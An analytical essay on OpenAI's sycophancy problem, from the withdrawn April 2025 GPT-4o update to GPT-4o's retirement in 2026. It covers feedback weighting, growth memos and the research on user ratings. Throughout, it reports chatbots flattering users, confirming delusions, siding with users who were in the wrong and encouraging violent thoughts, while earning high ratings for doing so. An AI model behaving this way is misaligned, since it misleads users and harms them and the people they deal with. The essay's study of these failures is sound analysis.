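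Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI now weights feedback toward long-term satisfaction, as it promised on 29 April. It has not published the feedback weights or said how it measures satisfaction over months. In August 2025 it defended return rates as a measure, but HH's trial users had also come back more often, so measuring over a longer period does not necessarily penalize flattery. It might be more useful to ask people weeks later whether they had followed a piece of advice and how it turned out, though this would be slow and expensive, and many people would not reply.

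### The easier promises

OpenAI kept its promise of a choice of personalities when it launched GPT-5 with four presets, including a cynical one and a supportive listener. It said that each met its internal standard for sycophancy, but did not publish the standard. The presets let people choose a drier or warmer tone without writing their own instructions. How the default should behave is a harder question, and OpenAI still decides it for people who never open the settings.

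To gather democratic input, OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people around the world, compared their views with the Model Spec and published the results in August 2025. It found broad agreement and changed some passages of the Spec where people had disagreed. The survey had a real effect on the text, but it concerned the written policy, and the April update had broken a rule already in that policy. Participants had no say over how OpenAI weighted reward signals in training or which model it launched.

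OpenAI promised an alpha phase only "in some cases". The closest thing to one in its recent system cards is for GPT-5.5, on which OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. Partners who test a model on coding and document work are unlikely to discover how it treats someone who asks for relationship advice. Ordinary users who volunteer would be more likely to notice, though they may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. An alpha test is also a small launch, so participants need the same protection from a harmful model as everyone else.

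The improvement in communication is easier to see. OpenAI described the April 2025 update in three sentences of release notes. By 2026 it was also publishing safety results for interim updates. The August card compares the new models with the original GPT-5.5 Instant and with its May and June updates, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate card for an October update. Some announcements now include known limitations. When GPT-5.3 Instant came out, VentureBeat reported that the model's answers could still sound stilted in Korean and Japanese, and that its safety card showed declines on self-harm and sexual content.

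Even so, one model's record is hard to follow over time. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.924 on the dynamic self-harm test in the May 2026 card and 0.816 on the test of the same name in August. OpenAI warns that it changes its datasets and graders, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. Readers could compare a new sycophancy score with the 0.052 from August 2025 only if OpenAI also retested the old model.

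OpenAI did not promise in either post to contact the people who had used HH. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told them that that week's answers might have validated their doubts or encouraged impulsive decisions. Users could read about the rollback on OpenAI's website, but someone who had stopped taking a medication with ChatGPT's encouragement and didn't follow the news might never have learned that the company had withdrawn the model that gave the advice.

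## Do users' ratings show what is good for them?

Someone whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop taking a medication in April 2025 may well have given the answer a thumbs-up. The rating could mean that they enjoyed the answer, that they would still approve of it after thinking it over, or that it did them good. OpenAI launched HH largely because test users liked it, which is a good reason only if the answers people enjoy are usually also ones they would approve of on reflection and benefit from.

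Users' ratings often do show what is good for them. A good recipe pleases the cook at once and still seems good after dinner. But a writer may dislike reading accurate criticism of a manuscript and be grateful for it a month later. Even after reflection, people can approve of answers that were bad for them. A person who has come to believe that their family sends radio signals through the walls may go on approving of every answer that confirmed this belief.

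### Advice that takes the user's side

The largest experiments on this question concern disputes between people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what a user had done. On average, the models approved 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

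One person in the study had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-voted human reply said the lack of cans meant visitors should take their trash with them. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the missing cans unfortunate.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect of such answers. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic chatbot, which approved of users about as often as leading commercial models do, or one that disapproved.

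| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. In these messages, 75% of those who got the disapproving answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic ones. Yet people rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

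These results don't prove that the sycophantic chatbot misled people about their real conflicts, since nobody established who had been in the wrong. But participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the two groups should have been in the wrong about equally often. The difference in how right they felt therefore came from the chatbot, not the facts of the conflict. Participants also rated the chatbot right after the conversation, as people usually do with a thumbs-up, before they could know how the conflict would turn out.

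Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, so their comparison was stark. They found that people often took neutral answers as approval. The stark comparison may explain why their participants wanted to return to the sycophantic chatbot, whereas *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that extra sycophancy did not increase demand in its experiment. People may dislike hearing that they behaved badly more than they enjoy additional praise.

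### Help that doesn't help

It is easier to measure whether an answer helped when the task has a right solution. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to improve two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student worked on one program with a chatbot that went along with their mistaken beliefs and on the other with one that corrected those beliefs. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each program.

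The researchers scored results on a scale where 0% was the faulty program's performance and 100% was that of a fully repaired one. Students averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, and the second score was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots mistaken questions at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, but they spent much more of their time following bad advice with the sycophantic one.

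Even so, the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. When the researchers asked how the chatbots differed, 17 of the 24 students failed to notice the sycophancy. One student blamed their worse result with the sycophantic chatbot on having asked uninformed questions, and a user who thinks this way has no reason to click thumbs-down.

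The study was small enough to miss modest differences in ratings, and one of its chatbots was built to endorse mistakes, so real assistants would probably do less damage. The students did rate the corrective chatbot higher on some narrower questions, such as whether it had helped them consider alternative ideas and whether the program had improved. Specific questions can therefore reveal differences that an overall rating misses.

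### When users regret the advice

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's 2023 paper on the sources of sycophancy, later used real conversations to study how Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues give examples such as Claude confirming that a user is the target of a conspiracy, pronouncing a partner "toxic", or writing a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards.

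The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation.

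To see what users thought of such conversations, the team examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
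| Signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values | Well below average |

Users in the last group of conversations often expressed regret. In the week of conversations from December, for example, some users sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Their ratings probably showed what they endorsed on reflection, because they had seen the consequences before they gave them. But most people who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they saw nothing to regret. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of the belief, and conversations of this kind still got better ratings than average.

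Asking people about advice weeks later would therefore reveal the message they regret sending but could easily miss the delusion. The evidence is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. But Sharma and colleagues found the pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just a result of people who ask about relationships giving higher ratings.

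### Do people come back because it helps?

HH's test users also returned to it more often. A return rate might seem better evidence than a click, because someone who comes back every day has had time to find out whether the answers were good.

Shortly before the April update, OpenAI published a study of its heaviest users, conducted with the MIT Media Lab. In the introduction to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) warned that a chatbot might exploit social cues, for example through sycophancy, to raise users' preference ratings. Their survey drew 4,076 responses from users of ChatGPT's voice mode, including 1,743 from very heavy users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority did.

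The companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes a trial in which 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

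People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier scores. The link was clearest among the heaviest users but modest overall. The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation.

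Although the trial was randomized, this result doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the subject, but participants decided how long to talk. Those who socialized less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so part of the link may be due to isolated people using it more. Adjusting for earlier scores can't account for events during the month. For example, someone who goes through a breakup in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the conversations help a little. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in both loneliness and socializing could be due to the season or holidays.

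The cause matters less, though, for judging a return rate. If the people who are becoming lonelier and more dependent use ChatGPT most, a company that treats frequent use as success will count some of its worst-off users among its best results, whether or not ChatGPT made them that way. The cause would matter much more if OpenAI wanted to know whether those people would be better off using ChatGPT less.

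### Delusional spirals

Some of the worst recorded outcomes involve very long use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group, who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the 391,562 messages in the logs, and its labels agreed with human ones about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

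More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to go on much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

The 80% figure is less informative than it looks because Moore and colleagues selected people who had already come to harm and did not compare them with ordinary users. If the same chatbots flatter everyone in 80% of their messages, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people became delusional. But the logs do show that someone can keep talking to a chatbot for thousands of messages while unwell, and usage data can make that person look like an enthusiastic customer.

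A different study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), tested how ChatGPT behaves with such users. It ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a person drawn to conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Half took place in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in the messages, and half through the programming interface that developers use. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5. This supports OpenAI's claim of an improvement, although GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

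The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. Ratings of single replies can't show this difference. The study was small, the users were simulated, and the human graders agreed only moderately. It also tested a later version of GPT-4o than HH, the withdrawn update, so it doesn't provide direct evidence about that update. Even the model name was an unreliable guide to behavior, since GPT-5's behavior through the API had changed from mostly harmful to mostly helpful within two months.

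### What an average leaves out

Harm to a small group barely changes an average rating, even if everyone in the group notices it. Suppose that 80% of users' ratings for an old model are thumbs-up, and that a more flattering model raises this to 82% in ordinary conversations. In one conversation out of 1,000, the new model also confirms a delusion, which is slightly more often than Claude showed a severe risk of distorting beliefs. Even if users gave all of those conversations a thumbs-down, about 81.9% of the new model's ratings would still be thumbs-up.

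| Thumbs-up share among the 1,000 | New model's overall thumbs-up share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81.92% |
| 82% | 82.00% |
| 90% | 82.01% |

The new model easily beats the old one even if all 1,000 people click thumbs-down. The last row is more realistic, given how well users rated the conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs. Phang and colleagues recommend studying the heaviest users separately because effects on them may disappear in a platform-wide average. That would help if a company looked at these users' health or relationships, but not if it looked only at their ratings, because in this example they are the most satisfied users.

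The people users talk about don't get to rate the answer. Suppose that 10,000 of the million conversations concern a quarrel, and that users apologize or admit fault at the same rates as in the letters from Cheng's experiments. Then 7,500 users would do so after talking to the disapproving chatbot, but only 5,000 after talking to the sycophantic one. Ratings would go up even though 2,500 fewer people received an apology or admission of fault. Some of those people might not deserve one, but the ratings wouldn't show which. Other people's thoughts and feelings were also the most common subject of possible false beliefs in the Claude conversations, so this problem isn't confined to a few unusual disputes.

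### May adults choose a flatterer?

People are entitled to choose things that aren't good for them, such as indulgent friends or horoscopes, and a company that denies them a flattering assistant for their own good is being paternalistic. Researchers can also be wrong about what a good answer is, particularly on personal matters such as a user's marriage. Two students in the programming experiment said that a friendly, positive tone encouraged them to ask questions, and one contrasted GPT-4o's friendliness with GPT-5, which they found "more like a scientist".

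Sharma and colleagues give this position some support. They write that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself, and that users' ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. An assistant that replaces a user's values with its own, however well-intentioned, could also disempower that user. The Model Spec leaves users some choice too, allowing flattery when they explicitly ask for it.

The strongest reply is that most people who get a sycophantic assistant haven't chosen one. Users got HH as an update to the default model. Most of the students didn't notice that a chatbot was sycophantic, and many people in the quarrel experiments thought the sycophantic model was objective. People who ask for an honest opinion and get praise don't know to discount it, as they would if they had asked for praise. Users can also consent only for themselves, not for someone who is waiting for them to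 apologize.

Another view is that, whatever adults may request, the default for hundreds of millions of people shouldn't depend on ratings given in a moment. Some of those people are ill or going through a divorce, and many will never open the settings. The evidence supports this view. Ratings seem to reflect fairly well whether users enjoyed an answer, but only sometimes whether they will regret it, and they reflect users' welfare poorly when users don't know that an answer has harmed them.

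But a company that stops relying on clicks, which at least come from users themselves, usually has to rely on its employees' opinion of what is good for users. Employees can misjudge users, as OpenAI's staff did in 2022 when they badly underestimated how useful people would find ChatGPT. They might also assume that a less warm assistant is safer, which isn't clear. In the month-long trial, people who used the engaging voice ended up less emotionally dependent than those who used text for the same amount of time. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer and its advantage faded with heavy use.

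This is a good reason to keep collecting ratings, but a weaker one for basing decisions on them. A company can ask narrower questions, ask again later and check answers against known solutions. For users who never come to doubt a delusion, it needs tests that don't depend on the user's approval, like those of Kirgis and colleagues.

A compromise would let users choose a personality while keeping some behavior fixed, such as telling them when they seem to be wrong. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, with 804 participants, Cheng and colleagues wrote both the approving and the disapproving replies in two styles, one warm and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This suggests that a company could offer the same honest answer in either a warm or a neutral style.

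The same result supports the best objection to this compromise. If style matters so little, letting users choose a style won't protect them from sycophancy and may give them a false sense of control. Some people who want a flattering assistant want to hear that they were right, and being warmly asked to apologize won't satisfy them. Style may also matter more over months than in a single reply, because warmth can build attachment. The lonely or unwell people who are most at risk might be the most likely to choose the warmest option.

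Whether a company should limit users' choice therefore depends on which behavior it sets for them. The evidence favors letting users decide how a model tells them they are wrong, but not leaving them with a model that, unknown to them, never does. An explicit request for flattery is harder to judge. Exaggerated praise in a birthday poem is harmless, but when a model constantly agrees with a user that their husband is to blame, it affects the husband, who has no say.

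## What happened when usage and behavior policy conflicted again?

In August 2025 many ChatGPT users asked OpenAI to bring back a more flattering model, and within days the company restored it for paying users. Over the next six months OpenAI faced versions of the April conflict three more times.

| Date | What users or usage figures favored | What policy or safety favored | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
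| August 2025 | Keeping GPT-4o | The less validating GPT-5 | Made GPT-5 the default, but restored GPT-4o for paying users |
| October 2025 | A warmer ChatGPT | Less emotional reliance on it | Promised more warmth and tightened the Model Spec |
| December 2025 | More reliance on user signals | Caution about those signals | Called for "better use" of them, with unknown effects on training |
| February 2026 | Mostly newer models | Removing GPT-4o | Removed it |

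OpenAI documented the product changes itself. Outsiders know its internal messages of October and December only from reporters, who quoted a few phrases.

A smaller case came before all of these, in June 2025, when OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. So OpenAI could withdraw an update without waiting for public ridicule. But that update was only meant to improve the length of responses, and there is no sign that users liked it much.

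### GPT-4o comes back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the new model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. GPT-5 was the better choice under the Model Spec's rule on sycophancy.

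Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. He said OpenAI would keep GPT-4o for paying users and decide when to retire it based on how many people used it. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, also attributes GPT-4o's return to the backlash over GPT-5's colder persona.

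Bringing back GPT-4o is not a clear case of popularity beating policy, because OpenAI had probably removed it mainly to tidy up the product, not for safety. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a way to simplify ChatGPT into a single system. Altman told reporters at the dinner, a week after the launch, that the company had assumed just about everyone would be happy with an upgrade and had not considered how attached some people were to the old model.

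It is also unclear whether any metric was involved. OpenAI has not reported a fall in usage or subscriptions from that week, and Altman said API revenue had roughly doubled in two days. Loud complaints may have been enough, as they were in April, when the loudest users wanted less flattery.

GPT-5 remained the default, so people who never chose a model got the more restrained one. Those who paid to keep GPT-4o probably included many of the people most attached to it. Altman described users in parasocial relationships with a model (one-sided attachments, like a fan's to a celebrity) as "a very small percentage". After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found potentially heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07%. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

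### Code Orange

By October, the coldness of GPT-5 had become a business problem. Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

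Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of the message from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. That is good evidence that Turley sent it, but they quote very little of it, and "safer" may be their word or his. OpenAI could meet the 5% target without flattering anyone, for example by giving faster answers or attracting users in new countries. But April's HH update would have counted as progress toward it, because users in the trial were more likely to come back daily. The reporters mention no matching goal for sycophancy or emotional reliance. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that the company aims for "healthy engagement".

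In the middle of the month Altman promised adults a ChatGPT personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. He said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

OpenAI had once settled a similar argument the other way. In 2020 its technology was used by Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Some OpenAI employees thought this was too risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so OpenAI had much less to lose by being cautious. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training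 chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI's written policy became stricter in the same month as the Code Orange. On 27 October OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if a user sees the assistant as a companion. The section has root-level authority, so no user or developer can switch it off. This is stronger written protection than the rule against sycophancy provided in the April version, where it had only user-level authority.

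The new section and the growth target conflict when a user's daily visits are themselves unhealthy reliance, but not when someone opens ChatGPT every day to check their code. OpenAI has not explained how it would weigh the two when they conflict. GPT-5.1, released in November, was warmer but slightly worse on emotional reliance.

OpenAI had meanwhile found a partial compromise for distressed users by routing the sensitive parts of conversations to models that handled them better. From 3 October, if a user had selected a model without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, ChatGPT sent those parts to an updated GPT-5 Instant. People could keep their favorite model for ordinary conversation, but ChatGPT switched models when their favorite was most dangerous, even if they objected.

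When Altman took questions in a livestream in late October, those about GPT-4o outnumbered all others, and many came from users who feared the new guardrails would take it away. "It's a model that some users really love," Altman replied, adding that it was also causing some users harm "that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now. The exchange appears in *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

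### The code red memo

On Monday 1 December 2025 Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. OpenAI ranks its priorities by color, and according to Search Engine Journal the memo moved the effort up from code orange. The areas for improvement included personalization, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT could answer.

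The pressure came mostly from Google. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that monthly users of Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November. It quotes Altman saying "you just don't let any competitor get oxygen". The code red was to last eight weeks.

About a week after the memo, Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman had told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* reports that he also wrote "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". According to the Journal's reporters, Altman thought that OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from higher engagement on its dashboards of daily active users.

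Several news organizations confirmed that the memo existed, but only the Journal reported the phrase about user signals. Bloomberg wrote that Altman didn't say exactly which fixes to prioritize. The phrase is also ambiguous. The Journal took it to mean relying more on users' clicks, but making better use of clicks could also mean filtering out the ones that reward flattery. But OpenAI had described part of the April update in much the same terms, as an attempt to make better use of user feedback, so the milder reading isn't very reassuring.

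OpenAI first responded publicly by referring reporters to a thread by Turley. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) quotes him saying that the company wanted to keep growing and to make ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal". The thread predates the Journal's report on user signals, so it isn't a response to that report. OpenAI told the Journal that it had limited the influence of user feedback but gave no figures.

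### Did later models learn more from user signals?

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what happened. GPT-5.2 appeared less than two weeks after the memo, and Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said the company had been working on it for months. She said the extra staff and attention helped with the launch. The memo came too late to have shaped much of the model's training.

GPT-5.3 Instant, from March 2026, is a better candidate. OpenAI wrote that it "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That could mean a reward trained on millions of clicks, or that staff read complaints about stilted answers and fixed them, but OpenAI didn't specify which in the release notes.

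Thirteen days later OpenAI updated the model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". A model would probably learn such phrases if its training rewarded it when users sent another message. It could equally have learned them from the many web pages written that way, so the phrases are only weak evidence of such a reward. The update is somewhat better evidence of what OpenAI was prepared to remove, because teasers are an obvious way to prolong a conversation.

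The clearest documented use of user preferences from this period concerned speed. On 10 January 2026, during the code red, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its standard and light settings because it had found that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut on 3 February. OpenAI said it was trying to balance speed against answer quality. No training reward was involved, but the trade-off partly resembles flattery because users notice a delay at once and may never notice a slightly worse answer.

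### Warmth as a setting

OpenAI's longer-term response to the conflict was to let users set part of ChatGPT's personality. By January 2026, they could choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said feedback from people who preferred the old model had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and these controls.

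Letting users adjust the warmth resolves part of the conflict, because people who want a warmer chatbot can have one without OpenAI imposing it on everyone. OpenAI could run the same sycophancy test at the lowest and highest warmth settings to check whether the warmer answers are also more flattering. The retirement announcement includes no results from such a test.

The settings also left open how warm the default should be, and OpenAI kept adjusting it. On 22 January it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone, although it had cut a similar instruction from GPT-4o's prompt in April 2025. On 10 February it updated the model again to make its tone "more measured and grounded". OpenAI gave no reason for the second update. It may have found that the first went too far, or it may just have been polishing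 the style.

### Why did OpenAI retire GPT-4o?

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because the newer models now had the improvements that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention sycophancy or harm in the announcement.

The Journal's report in To Vima gives a different reason, citing people briefed on the decision. Officials said in internal meetings that they were removing the model in part because its potential for harmful outcomes was difficult to contain, and they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The two accounts are compatible, since the Journal wrote "in part", and a company facing lawsuits has an obvious reason to leave harm out of a public announcement. A California judge had just consolidated 13 suits against OpenAI over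 suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the suits had helped push the company to act.

It is unclear how many people the 0.1% figure represents. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at about 100,000, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users, while the Journal thought it could be hundreds of thousands. If it refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, it would be 800,000. Usage was low partly because OpenAI had made GPT-4o hard to reach. By then only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. To illustrate with an invented number, if 5% of users paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice.

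Low usage also makes the retirement a poor test of OpenAI's priorities. People involved in the training had told the Journal that colleagues credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI kept it as the default during that growth. By the time OpenAI removed the model, nearly everyone had stopped using it, so the usage figures supported removal, as did the concern about harm.

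OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice. When it announced the retirement of two other little-used models that May, it allowed 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. The shorter notice would make sense if OpenAI wanted GPT-4o gone quickly, though it may also have lengthened its notice periods because of the protests. Under OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep the model until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular purposes. That is some evidence against an urgent danger, though those customers were probably less likely to treat the model as a companion.

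In the comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o behaved considerably worse than GPT-5. This is better evidence that the model itself was part of the problem than the case count from the Human Line Project, a support group for victims. The group told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for much of the period, so it would account for many cases even if it were no worse than other models.

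### The people who wanted to keep it

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, began crying when he heard of the plan. He told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. "Getting rid of it is evil," he said. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona, Jayce, had made her more confident and comfortable. She feared that losing the model could lead some users to suicide.

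More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Some campaigners thought it cruel to remove the model the day before Valentine's Day, since many people considered themselves to be in romantic relationships with it. Others compared the concern about mental health to the old panic over violent video games. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, thousands of messages about GPT-4o filled the chat.

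These accounts don't prove that GPT-4o did more good than harm, and nobody knows whether another model would have helped Estrella as much. The lawsuits don't prove the opposite either, because a terrible outcome after long conversations with a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the chatbot caused it. But the campaigners' distress was evidence that losing the model hurt some users. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users were losing a support system they relied on and might grieve as they would for a friend. OpenAI had helped to create that dependence, so it was partly responsible for how those users fared when they lost the model.

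Some users tried to rebuild the model on their own computers through the API, where OpenAI had not yet retired it. Their versions may have been riskier than the one in ChatGPT. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2025, it showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. The rebuilt versions may have behaved differently from the one in the study, but a company that withdraws a popular model can't assume that the users most attached to it will move to its safer replacement.

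### Disputes later in 2026

TechRadar reported in September 2026 that some users still found ChatGPT too flattering. Two months later, others were mourning GPT-5.6, a model released only that summer. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes fans who found the change "painful" and considered the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. People now protest even when OpenAI retires models not known for flattery, so some of the anger over GPT-4o was probably about losing something familiar.

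OpenAI's business had changed a good deal by then. Calcalist's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* reports a plan to shift from the consumer market toward coding tools and enterprise customers. DT Next's *High-wire act* describes the company dropping "side quests", such as its video generator Sora, before a possible stock market listing. In July 2026, business revenue exceeded consumer revenue for the first time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), which cites reporting by TIME. OpenAI also merged the product teams for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

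A company that earns most of its money from businesses has less to lose if consumers like ChatGPT slightly less. An employer paying for a coding agent cares more about whether the code works than whether the agent flatters the programmer. That should have reduced the pressure behind the Code Orange, but there is no direct evidence that it did. None of these reports says that OpenAI dropped its targets for daily users or gave users' ratings less weight in training. Business revenue can overtake consumer revenue while both are growing. Advertising, which the code red had only delayed, would make each consumer visit more valuable. OpenAI's updates to its everyday chat model in March and May 2026 were still largely about tone and conversational style.

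### Which way did the decisions go?

Behavior policy had more influence over the default model than it did in April 2025. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model and kept the new default despite the heaviest protest in the company's history. It also wrote a stricter rule on emotional reliance while under pressure to grow. But it let paying users keep choosing GPT-4o for six months, as they wanted, although Altman had publicly acknowledged that the model was harming some people. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when few people still used it.

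The code red is the hardest episode to judge, and probably the most important, because a change in the training reward affects everyone but doesn't appear in any menu. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI gave users' clicks more weight after December 2025, which would repeat part of what went wrong in April 2025, or learned to filter and balance them better, as it had promised.

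## Who can overrule the metrics, inside the company or outside it?

If OpenAI did give users' clicks more weight after the code red, outsiders don't know who made that choice. At least six kinds of decision shape a ChatGPT model's character, and OpenAI has named the people behind very few of them.

| Decision | Who makes it, as far as is known | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the Model Spec | A broad group from several departments | None directly |
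| Choosing and weighting rewards | Post-training researchers; it is unclear who approves the final weights | They shape the candidates but have no known veto |
| Choosing the tests | Research and safety staff | A failed test stops a launch only if OpenAI has made it blocking |
| Approving the launch | Unnamed; Nick Turley oversaw the April 2025 update | Can block |
| Editing the system prompt | Unnamed | Can change a released model within hours |
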